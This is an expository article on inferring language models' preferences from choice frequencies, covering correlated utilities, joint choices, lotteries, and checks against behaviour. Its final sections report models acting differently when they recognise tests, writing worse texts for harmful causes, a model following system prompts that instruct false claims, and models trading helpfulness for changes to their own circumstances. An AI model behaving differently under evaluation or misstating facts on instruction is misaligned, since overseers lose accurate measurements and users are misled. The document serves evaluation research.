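When the choice frequencies leave a wide range for a claim, the evaluator has to ask something different or assume more about the orderings, because repeating the same questions won't narrow the range much. Fishburn's two choosers are a hard test for either approach, because they give the same choice frequencies on every menu. Suppose again that a and b are clinics in Leeds and York, and that c and d are parks in Leeds and York. The *same-city chooser* draws abcd or badc, so it favours one city for both projects. The *split-city chooser* draws abdc or bacd, so it favours one city for the clinic and the other for the park.

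### Menus of three or more

A third option can reveal correlations that pairs hide. Suppose a model splits evenly on every pair from a, b and c, and its utilities follow bell curves that may be correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between b's lead over a and b's lead over c. Then

$$P(b\text{ from }\{a,b,c\})=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

The pairwise probabilities are one half whatever ρ is, so they can't be used to estimate it. If the utilities are independent with equal spread, ρ is 0.5 and the model picks b from all three options a third of the time. If it picks b only 10% of the time, ρ is about −0.81. Then, when b's sampled utility is far above a's, it is usually below c's, as one would expect from a model that switches between two opposed views with b in the middle.

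*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more alternatives, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit the same pairwise probabilities. It also proves that adding choices from menus of three leaves only one combination, once the evaluator has fixed the zero point and unit of utility.

In a test of this, a fitted model was given one person's ranking of four items and had to predict that person's choice between two others. In simulated data where the items differed only in how their utilities were correlated, a model fitted to pairs was right 50% of the time, and one fitted to menus of three 79%. The gain was much smaller on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, where average popularity already predicts a lot. In the one data set where everyone had ranked every type of sushi, accuracy rose from 65% with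 pairs to 68% with menus of three, and a logit model with no correlations reached 66%.

Adding the necessary menus of three to the pairs would only about double the number of menus. Fifty alternatives form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 menus of three, but the proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues requires only the 1,176 menus of three that include one fixed reference alternative. Correcting for position takes more questions per menu, because a menu of three has six possible orders and a pair has two.

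Rare choices are a bigger problem, because the number of answers that guarantees a given accuracy rises with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three alternatives. Halving γ multiplies that number by almost 17 million. This is the worst case, so fewer answers may be enough in practice. But Fishburn's choosers never put c above a, so γ is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

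Without the bell-curve assumption, even the choice probabilities from every menu generally don't determine the distribution when there are four or more alternatives. A correlated utility model fitted to such data will still give an estimate of how often the language model favours one city for both projects, but that estimate will depend on the assumed shape of the curves.

An evaluator may not need to offer every menu to learn everything that menus can reveal. Turansick shows that it can be enough to start with the full menu and then offer the menus made by removing, one at a time, each alternative that the model sometimes picks. The evaluator continues this way along every link of the menu network that has positive flow. If some mixture of orderings fits the model's choices, the choice probabilities from these menus determine all the others. The procedure takes four menus instead of eleven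 for Fishburn's choosers, and would take 17 instead of 262,125 for a model that always followed one ranking of 18 watches. It saves no menus if the model uses every possible ordering at least some of the time, and an evaluator who misses a rare choice can miss a whole branch of the network.

### Several questions in one session

Fishburn's choosers differ in which preferences occur together, so the evaluator can try to distinguish them by offering the two clinics and then the two parks in the same session, over many sessions. If one ordering lasts for the whole session, the same-city chooser always picks a clinic and a park in the same city, and the split-city chooser never does. For a chooser that draws from all four orderings, the share of sessions with matching cities gives the combined weight of abcd and badc.

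Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, proves that if an analyst can observe choices made together from any number of menus, the distribution over preferences is unique, whatever kinds of preference it contains. Lin thinks it far-fetched to expect such complete data. Joint choices are easy to collect from a language model but hard to interpret.

When a model answers immediately, its computation before the first answer is the same in every session. The first answer, now part of the prompt, is the only random thing the second answer can depend on. If the answers match, the first must have influenced the second through the transcript, because no hidden ordering differed between sessions. The joint frequencies can still predict what an agent will do over several steps, since its earlier choices will also be in its prompt. But they can't show which orderings produced the answers in fresh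 sessions.

A model's earlier answer can strongly affect its later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a first answer of "Yes" or "No" into the transcripts of 22 open-weight models and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Changing the first answer shifted the second, though not always towards agreement. Armstrong also pushed the models' internal states in the direction associated with a "Yes". This moved the second answer the opposite way for up to 21% of questions in three base models, and for 14% to 49% in the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

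Experiments on repeated questions also give mixed evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again after showing it advice. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the second prompt included its first answer and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced that answer. When the prompt included the first answer but the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer.

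By contrast, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, found that GPT-4o varied its answers more when it could see its earlier ones. They asked each question in 30 fresh sessions and then 30 times in a single conversation. On opinion questions, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 89% to 68% on average. Vo and colleagues suggest that an answer that stays as common in the single conversation reflects a genuine preference. But a model may take 30 repetitions of a question as a request for variety, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that its preference is weak.

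One way to check how much the transcript matters is to reverse the order of the questions. If a single preference ordering lasts for the session, each pair of answers is equally frequent whichever question comes first. An evaluator should compare the frequencies of all the pairs, because the rate of agreement can stay the same while they change. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Clinton scored 50% when his name came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore scored 68% when first and 60% when second. The share of people who gave different answers for the two men was about 22% in both orders.

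Reversing the order of the questions can also fail when it is most needed. Suppose a model repeats its previous choice of city half the time and otherwise answers afresh. If it picks the Leeds clinic 80% of the time and the Leeds park 40% of the time in fresh sessions, it will pick the Leeds park 60% of the time after the clinic question, and the evaluator will notice the change. But if it splits evenly on both questions in fresh sessions, each city still gets 50% in either order. The two answers match in 75% of sessions, as they would if abcd and badc had weights of 3/8 each and the other two orderings had 1/8 each.

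Swapping the labels on one of the questions can reveal whether a model is just repeating its last letter. Such a model looks like the same-city chooser if Leeds is option A both times, but like the split-city chooser if Leeds is A for the clinic and B for the park.

The evaluator also needs a baseline for how much answers ordinarily vary. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) put 36 questions to each simulated respondent in a single call. When the questionnaire was repeated in the same order, up to 14% of respondents changed their answer to a given question. With a random order, up to 32% did.

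Models that reason before answering allow a better design. The model writes about its priorities without choosing anything, and the evaluator then copies the session, asking about the clinics in one copy and the parks in the other. Neither copy contains the other's answer, so if the answers match more often than chance, the shared text must be the cause. The design needs many separate texts, and it assumes that a general statement of priorities resembles the model's reasoning about each question. Writing the statement may also make the model favour one city more consistently than it otherwise would.

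### "Equal" and "cannot compare"

Forced choices also hide neutrality. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, model each answer as coming from a chooser who has stable tendencies but must toss a fair coin whenever they have no preference. In this model, anonymous forced answers show the average lean towards one option, but not how often choosers are neutral or how much their tendencies differ.

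An even split could mean that every chooser sometimes prefers a and sometimes prefers b, that half always pick a and half always pick b, or that nobody has a preference. If neutral answers divide equally between a and b, the neutral share in a 70–30 split could be anything from zero to 60%. At 60%, the remaining 40% of answers all express a preference for a.

Adding an "equal" or "cannot compare" option lets researchers measure the neutral share directly. 185 answers are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, according to the bounds that Saravanan and colleagues derive.

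Measuring how much the choosers' tendencies differ requires two answers from the same chooser. For a reasoning model, the chooser could be one reasoning text, from which the evaluator samples two answers. Suppose answers from different texts disagree 50% of the time, but answers from the same text disagree only 10% of the time. Twice the difference, 0.8, is the variance between texts in the average answer, on a scale where 1 means that half the texts always lead to option a and half always lead to option b. The bounds on sampling error call for about 3,500 pairs of answers and 14,000 single answers to keep the error in this variance within 0.1, though fewer will often be enough. When a model answers a fixed prompt immediately, every answer comes from the same chooser, so this variance is zero.

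All this assumes that adding the "equal" option only reveals existing neutrality. An evaluator can test this by asking the question with and without that option in separate sessions. If the model picks a 50% of the time, b 10% and "equal" 40%, it should pick a 70% of the time when forced to choose, because half of the neutral answers go to each option. If it picks a 40% of the time, b 30% and "equal" 30%, the forced figure should be 55%. A forced figure of 70% in this second case would mean that the extra option had changed the model's preferences or that its forced guesses were not even. Averaging over both presentation orders helps to even out the guesses.

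Models differ in how readily they answer "cannot compare". *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a description of someone's preferences and asked questions, only some of which the description settled. One change to the test made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at recognising unsettled questions, but it also made a Claude 4.5 model call some settled questions unsettled. GPT-5.2 often stopped searching too early and declared two items incomparable when a chain of preferences linked them. A high rate of "cannot compare" answers may therefore reflect how the model handles the task rather than how it values the options.

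The model should be offered "equal" and "cannot compare" as separate answers. A small improvement to one option should break a tie, but it may not produce a preference if the model can't compare the two. *Mind the Gap* records "Equal" and "Depends" separately and leaves both out of its rankings. Fishburn's choosers always have a strict preference, so neither answer would help with them.

### Choices between lotteries

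A lottery can combine two choices in a single answer. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the government builds a clinic or a park, and the model has to choose the city for each case in advance:

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Who picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds clinic | Leeds park | Same-city chooser, half the time |
| 2 | York clinic | York park | Same-city chooser, half the time |
| 3 | Leeds clinic | York park | Split-city chooser, half the time |
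| 4 | York clinic | Leeds park | Split-city chooser, half the time |

These predictions hold if the chooser obeys *expected utility*, meaning it values a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Its choice for heads then doesn't depend on what happens after tails. It picks plan 1 exactly when it ranks a above b and c above d, so the frequency of plan 1 is the joint probability of those two rankings, which can't be inferred from choices on ordinary menus. The transcript contains no earlier answer that could influence the choice.

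Lin uses this property to explain a 2006 theorem by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. If every preference a chooser might draw obeys expected utility, the choice frequencies for lotteries uniquely determine the distribution over preferences.

In *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin gives a shorter proof that also shows how to collect the data. If the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, and the utilities of $0 and $100 are set to 0 and 1, the chooser prefers a gamble with probability t of winning $100 to a certain $50 whenever the utility of $50 is below t. Varying t reveals how often that utility falls below each level. With more prizes, lotteries that mix them reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of their utilities. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, these distributions determine how all the utilities vary together.

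Pairs of lotteries are enough for this, but an exact answer would take infinitely many. The plans are more practical for a specific claim, although their number doubles with each additional choice, so six choices would take 64 plans.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of expected utility. A model might care about fairness and pick plan 3 or 4 because both cities then have a chance of getting something. It would look like the split-city chooser even if it always favoured the same city for both projects when asked about them separately. One check is whether the combined frequency of the two plans that include the Leeds clinic equals the frequency with which the model picks that clinic over the York one. This can expose some violations, but a model that cares about fairness would pass if it split evenly between plans 3 and 4.

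Some weaker theories also give a unique answer. Lin proves that the answer is still unique if choosers are averse to disappointment in a particular way, which adds one number to expected utility. With four or more prizes, it is not unique under *weighted expected utility*, in which each prize has a weight that makes its probability count for more or less. The choices are enough to work out how the chooser trades off prizes around any one lottery, but not which trade-offs around different lotteries belong to the same draw. Fishburn found the same kind of gap for orderings.

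It is unclear whether language models meet the condition. The theorem requires each separate draw to obey expected utility, but the gamble experiment by Mazeika and colleagues compared mean utilities. Even choice frequencies that fit the theory perfectly wouldn't establish that each draw obeys it. Lin describes a population in which everyone violates expected utility, but in such varied directions that the violations cancel out and the choice frequencies are the same as if everyone obeyed the theory.

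### Restricting the possible orderings

An evaluator can also get a unique answer by ruling out some orderings in advance. The *single-crossing* model, which Jose Apesteguia and colleagues introduced in 2017, places the alternatives on a line, such as policies from left to right. It assumes that the chooser's orderings also form a sequence, in which each pair of alternatives swaps order at most once, always in the direction set by the line. With four alternatives, such a sequence can contain at most 7 of the 24 possible orderings.

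This works well if the alternatives are in the right order along the line, but the choice frequencies may not show whether they are. Turansick applies the model to Fishburn's example. If the evaluator orders the alternatives a, b, c, d, only the same-city chooser fits the model. If the evaluator orders them a, b, d, c, only the split-city chooser fits.

As Lin describes it, Elchin Suleymanov's *branching-independent* model, published in 2024, gives exactly one distribution over orderings for any choice probabilities that a mixture of orderings can explain. The model assumes that, once the top group of alternatives is fixed, the order within that group is independent of the order of the rest. Cheung and Masatlioglu use the same approach to get unique answers in their theory of labels and framing.

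The table shows what each assumption implies when a and b always rank above c and d:

| Assumption | Chance of "a over b and c over d" if both are at 50% | The same if they are at 95% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.50 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Single-crossing along a, b, c, d | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Single-crossing along a, b, d, c | 0 | 0.85 |
| Branching-independent | 0.25 | 0.855 |

Each single-crossing assumption gives one end of the range, and branching independence gives the product of the two probabilities. Branching independence can fit any data that some mixture of orderings can fit, so a good fit is no evidence that the two preferences are independent.

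Assumptions about money are easier to test. Under *quasi-linear* utility, the value of an option is the item's dollar value plus the money the chooser has left. Lin notes that Yang and Kopylov proved in 2023 that only one distribution over preferences fits the choice probabilities if all the preferences have this form. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether models' answers fitted a single utility of this kind as prices changed, and found inconsistencies. These are evidence against the models having one fixed list of dollar values, but a model that drew a new list for each question could also produce them. The paper recommends repeating the audit for each new application before relying on the numbers.

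Evaluators can also fit one assumed utility function to choices from different tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten kinds of economic choice, including tasks in which the language model divides money between itself and others or pays to retire carbon permits. No single task identifies all the preference parameters, but the tasks together do if the utility function has the assumed form. The estimates also depend on a model of error, in which choices follow a softmax rule with occasional random lapses.

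### What access to logits adds

Logits give exact choice probabilities for immediate answers, so they remove sampling error, but they can't narrow a range that exact probabilities leave open. For Fishburn's choosers, logits confirm that every relevant split is exactly even, and the range remains 0 to 0.50.

Access to logits also means that collecting joint answers takes fewer model calls. Kang reads the probability of each answer to the first question, places each answer in the transcript in turn, and reads the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the exact frequency of each pair of answers. Two questions take three prompts in each order, or 24 in total to cover both orders and every assignment of two labels to the options. The result still describes how the model reacts to its own first answer.

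A model's answers may also vary little. When Kang tried the method on a small Qwen3 model, the answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and for 7 of 8 when the model played a survey respondent. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to each question, the frequencies of the individual answers determine almost everything about how often they occur together.

When a model reasons before answering, the logits give the probability of an answer only for the particular reasoning text that precedes it. The evaluator still has to sample reasoning texts and average the probabilities. With 100 texts, the standard error can be as high as 5 percentage points, even if the probability for each text is exact.

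## Checking inferred preferences against behaviour

Even if better data left one possible distribution over orderings, that distribution would describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. An evaluator may also want to know whether the model acts on those preferences, for example by working harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Because developers train models to help people, the answers may also partly reflect the model's prediction of what the user wants.

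### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models write better when success would bring about an outcome they prefer. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The four kinds of outcome were saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies.

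The first step, fitting Thurstone's model to each model's pairwise choices within each kind of outcome, produced 28 rankings. All passed the minimum of 85% accuracy on held-out pairs, and the average was 94.4%.

The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome, which was from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three language models, which were not told the promised outcomes, judged which text in each pair was better. They judged 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome.

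The texts written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judging procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Added appeal stressing the need to do well | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
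| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

They conclude that the choice questions reveal how a model ranks outcomes, but that these rankings don't motivate it when it writes. Several other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is that the models were already writing as well as they could. The appeal to do well improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, which largely rules this out. It lengthened the failure reports by 66 words on average and made their proposed fixes more concrete, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two words. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes were also no better than the ordinary texts that the appeal had improved on.

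The models must have taken some account of the sponsor's promise, since they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, and a poor text may be a mild form of refusal. A model could put less effort into a text for a harmful cause without putting more into one for a good cause. It might also treat the promised funding as fiction.

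Small differences between the outcomes don't seem to explain this result. Larger gaps in fitted utility didn't lead to more wins, and the models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 people than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

The experiment could have missed small effects in individual models. With 300 pairs for each combination of model and task, and a correction for testing 28 combinations, a high-ranked outcome had to win roughly 59% of the time to count as an improvement. The average over all combinations is more informative because its confidence interval excludes a win rate above 53.6%.

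It is harder to tell whether the models never held the preferences or held them but did not let them affect the quality of their work. A translator may care much more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both. Developers want models to be reliable in the same way, so effort may be a poor measure of preferences.

A model's preferences may influence what it recommends or agrees to do more than how well it performs tasks. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The null result is therefore good evidence that these rankings don't drive effort in writing, but weak evidence about how an agent would decide where to send aid.

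### Choosing between tasks

Questions about tasks are closer to ordinary use, because the model could do what it picks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had fairly similar preferences when they chose between twelve options. Ten were tasks that Claude Opus 4 had particularly liked or disliked, such as designing a deep-sea creature or planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. The other two were doing nothing and doing anything the model chose.

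A Bradley–Terry model gave each option a rating, with doing nothing set to zero. Each task's rating had the same sign for both language models, so both ranked the same tasks above doing nothing. The sizes of the ratings differed between the language models and also depended on the answer format. When the language models could answer freely, they often refused to choose between two tasks with negative ratings.

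The models also chose between sequences of two tasks. If the ratings measure how much a model values each task, a sequence's rating should be close to the sum of its two tasks' ratings. Sequence ratings correlated with these sums for both models, but far from perfectly. For GPT-5 mini, a straight line fitted to the sums predicted ratings that were too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for sequences of more neutral ones.

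Claude Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. Adding up the single-task ratings can't produce this result, because tasks rated above doing nothing would form a sequence also rated above it. The extra work may have lowered the sequences' ratings. This comparison checks one set of choices against another rather than against behaviour, since neither model had to carry out the tasks it picked.

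Anthropic measures task preferences on a much larger scale in its system cards, which report the tests it runs before releasing a model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, used two methods. In the first, researchers varied one feature of a task, such as its difficulty, and measured how often the model chose each version over tasks from a fixed set. In the second, the model chose between two tasks at a time in a 50-round tournament of 3,640 realistic tasks. The researchers then calculated Elo ratings, which come from chess and, like the Bradley–Terry model, give each task a single score.

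Mythos 5.1 preferred harmless tasks to harmful ones, as all the earlier Claude models had. It also preferred tasks that involved inventing something, had high stakes, or left it some control over the result. Its 20 highest-rated tasks included questions about AI alignment, mathematical problems with deadlines, and urgent requests for personal help. The lowest-rated tasks included covert sabotage, harassment and misinformation.

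Anthropic also had Mythos 5.1 choose between being more helpful to users and changes to its own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations. It chose the change to its circumstances 25% of the time, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 almost never made that choice when the alternative was to prevent anything worse than a brief annoyance to someone.

The company says that any combination of the model's character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare may affect the results, and that it can't yet separate their effects. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that earlier model's welfare tests, objects that such tests rely on the model's answers to questions it may simply have become better at answering.

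The system card also gives a reason not to assume that a model is at ease while doing the tasks it chooses. Mythos 5.1 slightly preferred difficult tasks, but almost all the distress it expressed during the later stages of training came on tasks that were difficult or hard to verify. These findings don't contradict each other, since people can also enjoy choosing hard work and then find it frustrating, but an evaluator who had only the choices would not have predicted the distress.

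A newer system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

### Whose preferences the choices express

A shopping agent that usually picks the cheaper of two hotels may have its own tendency to save money, or it may predict that the user wants to. Leaving the user out of the prompt doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the model can still predict what a typical user would want. Describing the user can change the choices greatly, as it did when Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that a business traveller's company was paying.

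Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, separates two properties that such choices mix together. *Alignment* is how similar the model's own preferences are to the user's. *Compliance* is the probability, α, that the model sets its own preferences aside and follows the user's. Write H_S(x) for the probability that the user would pick option x from menu S, and M_S(x) for the probability that the model would pick it if it followed only its own preferences. When the model chooses for the user, it picks x with probability

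$$P_S(x)=\alpha H_S(x)+(1-\alpha)M_S(x)$$

H and M are both softmax choice probabilities with fixed scores. H is the value of x to the user divided by the total value to the user of the options on the menu. M is the same ratio calculated with values to the model.

In Suleymanov's example, the user values x, y and z in the ratio 3:2:1, the model values them in the ratio 1:2:3, and compliance is one half:

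| Menu | User's choices | Model's own choices | What the model picks for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | x 1/2, y 1/3, z 1/6 | x 1/6, y 1/3, z 1/2 | x 1/3, y 1/3, z 1/3 |
| {x, y} | x 3/5, y 2/5 | x 1/3, y 2/3 | x 7/15, y 8/15 |

The model is averaging two opposite sets of preferences, but an evaluator who saw only the last column for the full menu might conclude that it was indifferent. The evidence for averaging is that the model's odds between x and y change from 1:1 to 7:8 when z is removed from the menu.

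The odds of x over y fall when z is removed because the user's preferences, which favour x, then account for a smaller share of the choices between x and y. With all three options available, the model's own preferences lead to z half the time and the user's only a sixth of the time, so the user's preferences account for 5/8 of the choices that go to x or y. Without z, they account for half.

The size of this change reveals α. Let S be the full menu and T the menu {x, y}. Then

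$$\alpha=\frac{P_S(x)P_T(y)-P_S(y)P_T(x)}{P_S(x)H_T(y)+H_S(x)P_T(y)-P_T(x)H_S(y)-H_T(x)P_S(y)}$$

The numerator measures how far the model's odds change between the two menus, and is 1/45 here. The denominator compares the model's odds on each menu with the user's odds on the other, and is 2/45, so α is 1/2. The evaluator can then subtract the user's part of each choice probability to find the model's own preferences. For x on the full menu, this gives (1/3 − 1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2), or 1/6, as in the table.

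If the odds never change, the model always follows the user, never does, or has the same preferences as the user. The evaluator can recognise a model that never follows a user with different preferences, because its choices will differ from the user's. But a model that always follows the user makes the same choices as one that shares the user's preferences, so this method can't distinguish them. The difference matters if the model later becomes less compliant, because a model with opposite preferences would start to work against the user, while one with the same preferences would go on making the same choices.

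The method needs choices by both the user and the model from the same menus, including at least one menu of three or more options. The evaluator can use an artificial user, generating its choices from known values and giving them to the model as a guide. This makes it easy to keep the user's odds constant across menus, as the method requires.

 

The method also needs many answers, because the change in odds can be small. In the example, removing z lowers x's share of the choices between x and y from 50% to 47%. Even if the evaluator knew the user's probabilities exactly, 200 answers from the model on each of these two menus would give α a standard error of about 0.39, which is far too large for a number between 0 and 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 3,000 answers per menu.

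Usually only the model's choices are available, because the user has handed over the decision. Suleymanov proves that with four or more options, these choices are generally enough to recover both sets of preferences, but not which set belongs to the user. Swapping the two sets and replacing α with 1 − α gives the same choice probabilities. An evaluator could measure how much the two sets differ, but couldn't tell a model that follows the user 80% of the time from one that does so 20% of the time.

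Odds can also change for other reasons, as they did in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, whose prompts didn't describe a user with different preferences. An evaluator who assumed the formula was correct might mistake such a change for partial compliance.

One check is whether values of α calculated from different combinations of menus agree, as they should if the formula holds. Another is whether any mixture of orderings fits the model's choices. If none does, the formula can't describe the model, because an average of two softmax choices with fixed scores is always a mixture of orderings.

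### From evaluation to deployment

A model's choice frequencies in an evaluation may not hold in actual use, where the prompts are different. Companies usually place a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt. The model was also more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to make false claims, if it judged the harm to be low. An evaluator who wants to predict choices in a particular product should therefore include that product's system prompt.

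The product may also add safeguards outside the model, so a user may be unable to get help with a task that the model would have chosen. Anthropic ran its preference tests on Mythos 5.1, but the version available to the general public was Fable 5.1, which has identical weights and additional safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Updates can quickly make results outdated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1. Some preferences persist between versions, such as the aversion to harmful tasks, but others change. Mythos 5 particularly liked inventing languages, but Mythos 5.1 didn't, and it had a stronger preference for high-stakes tasks. An evaluator can repeat a sample of the old questions after each update to see which results still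 hold.

A model may also choose differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

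These percentages don't measure how much the choices changed, or in which direction, and cheema criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of either. The effect could be large. Suppose a model recognises 80% of an evaluator's prompts as tests, and picks the safer option 95% of the time on those and 60% on the rest. The evaluation would record it picking the safer option 88% of the time, but in ordinary use the rate could be 60%.

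Simple preference questions may be especially easy to recognise as tests, because users rarely ask a model to choose between a long series of unrelated options. When asked to choose between denying the Holocaust and spreading extremism in schools, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused both and described the requests as a test of whether it would cooperate.

When the model answers immediately, repeating a prompt doesn't help to measure this effect, because there are no samples from an unsuspecting model to compare with the others. The evaluator has to change the prompt instead, for example by building the same choice into realistic work. The evaluator could give an agent a queue of tasks with time to finish only some of them, then compare the tasks it completes with the ones it preferred in the forced choices.
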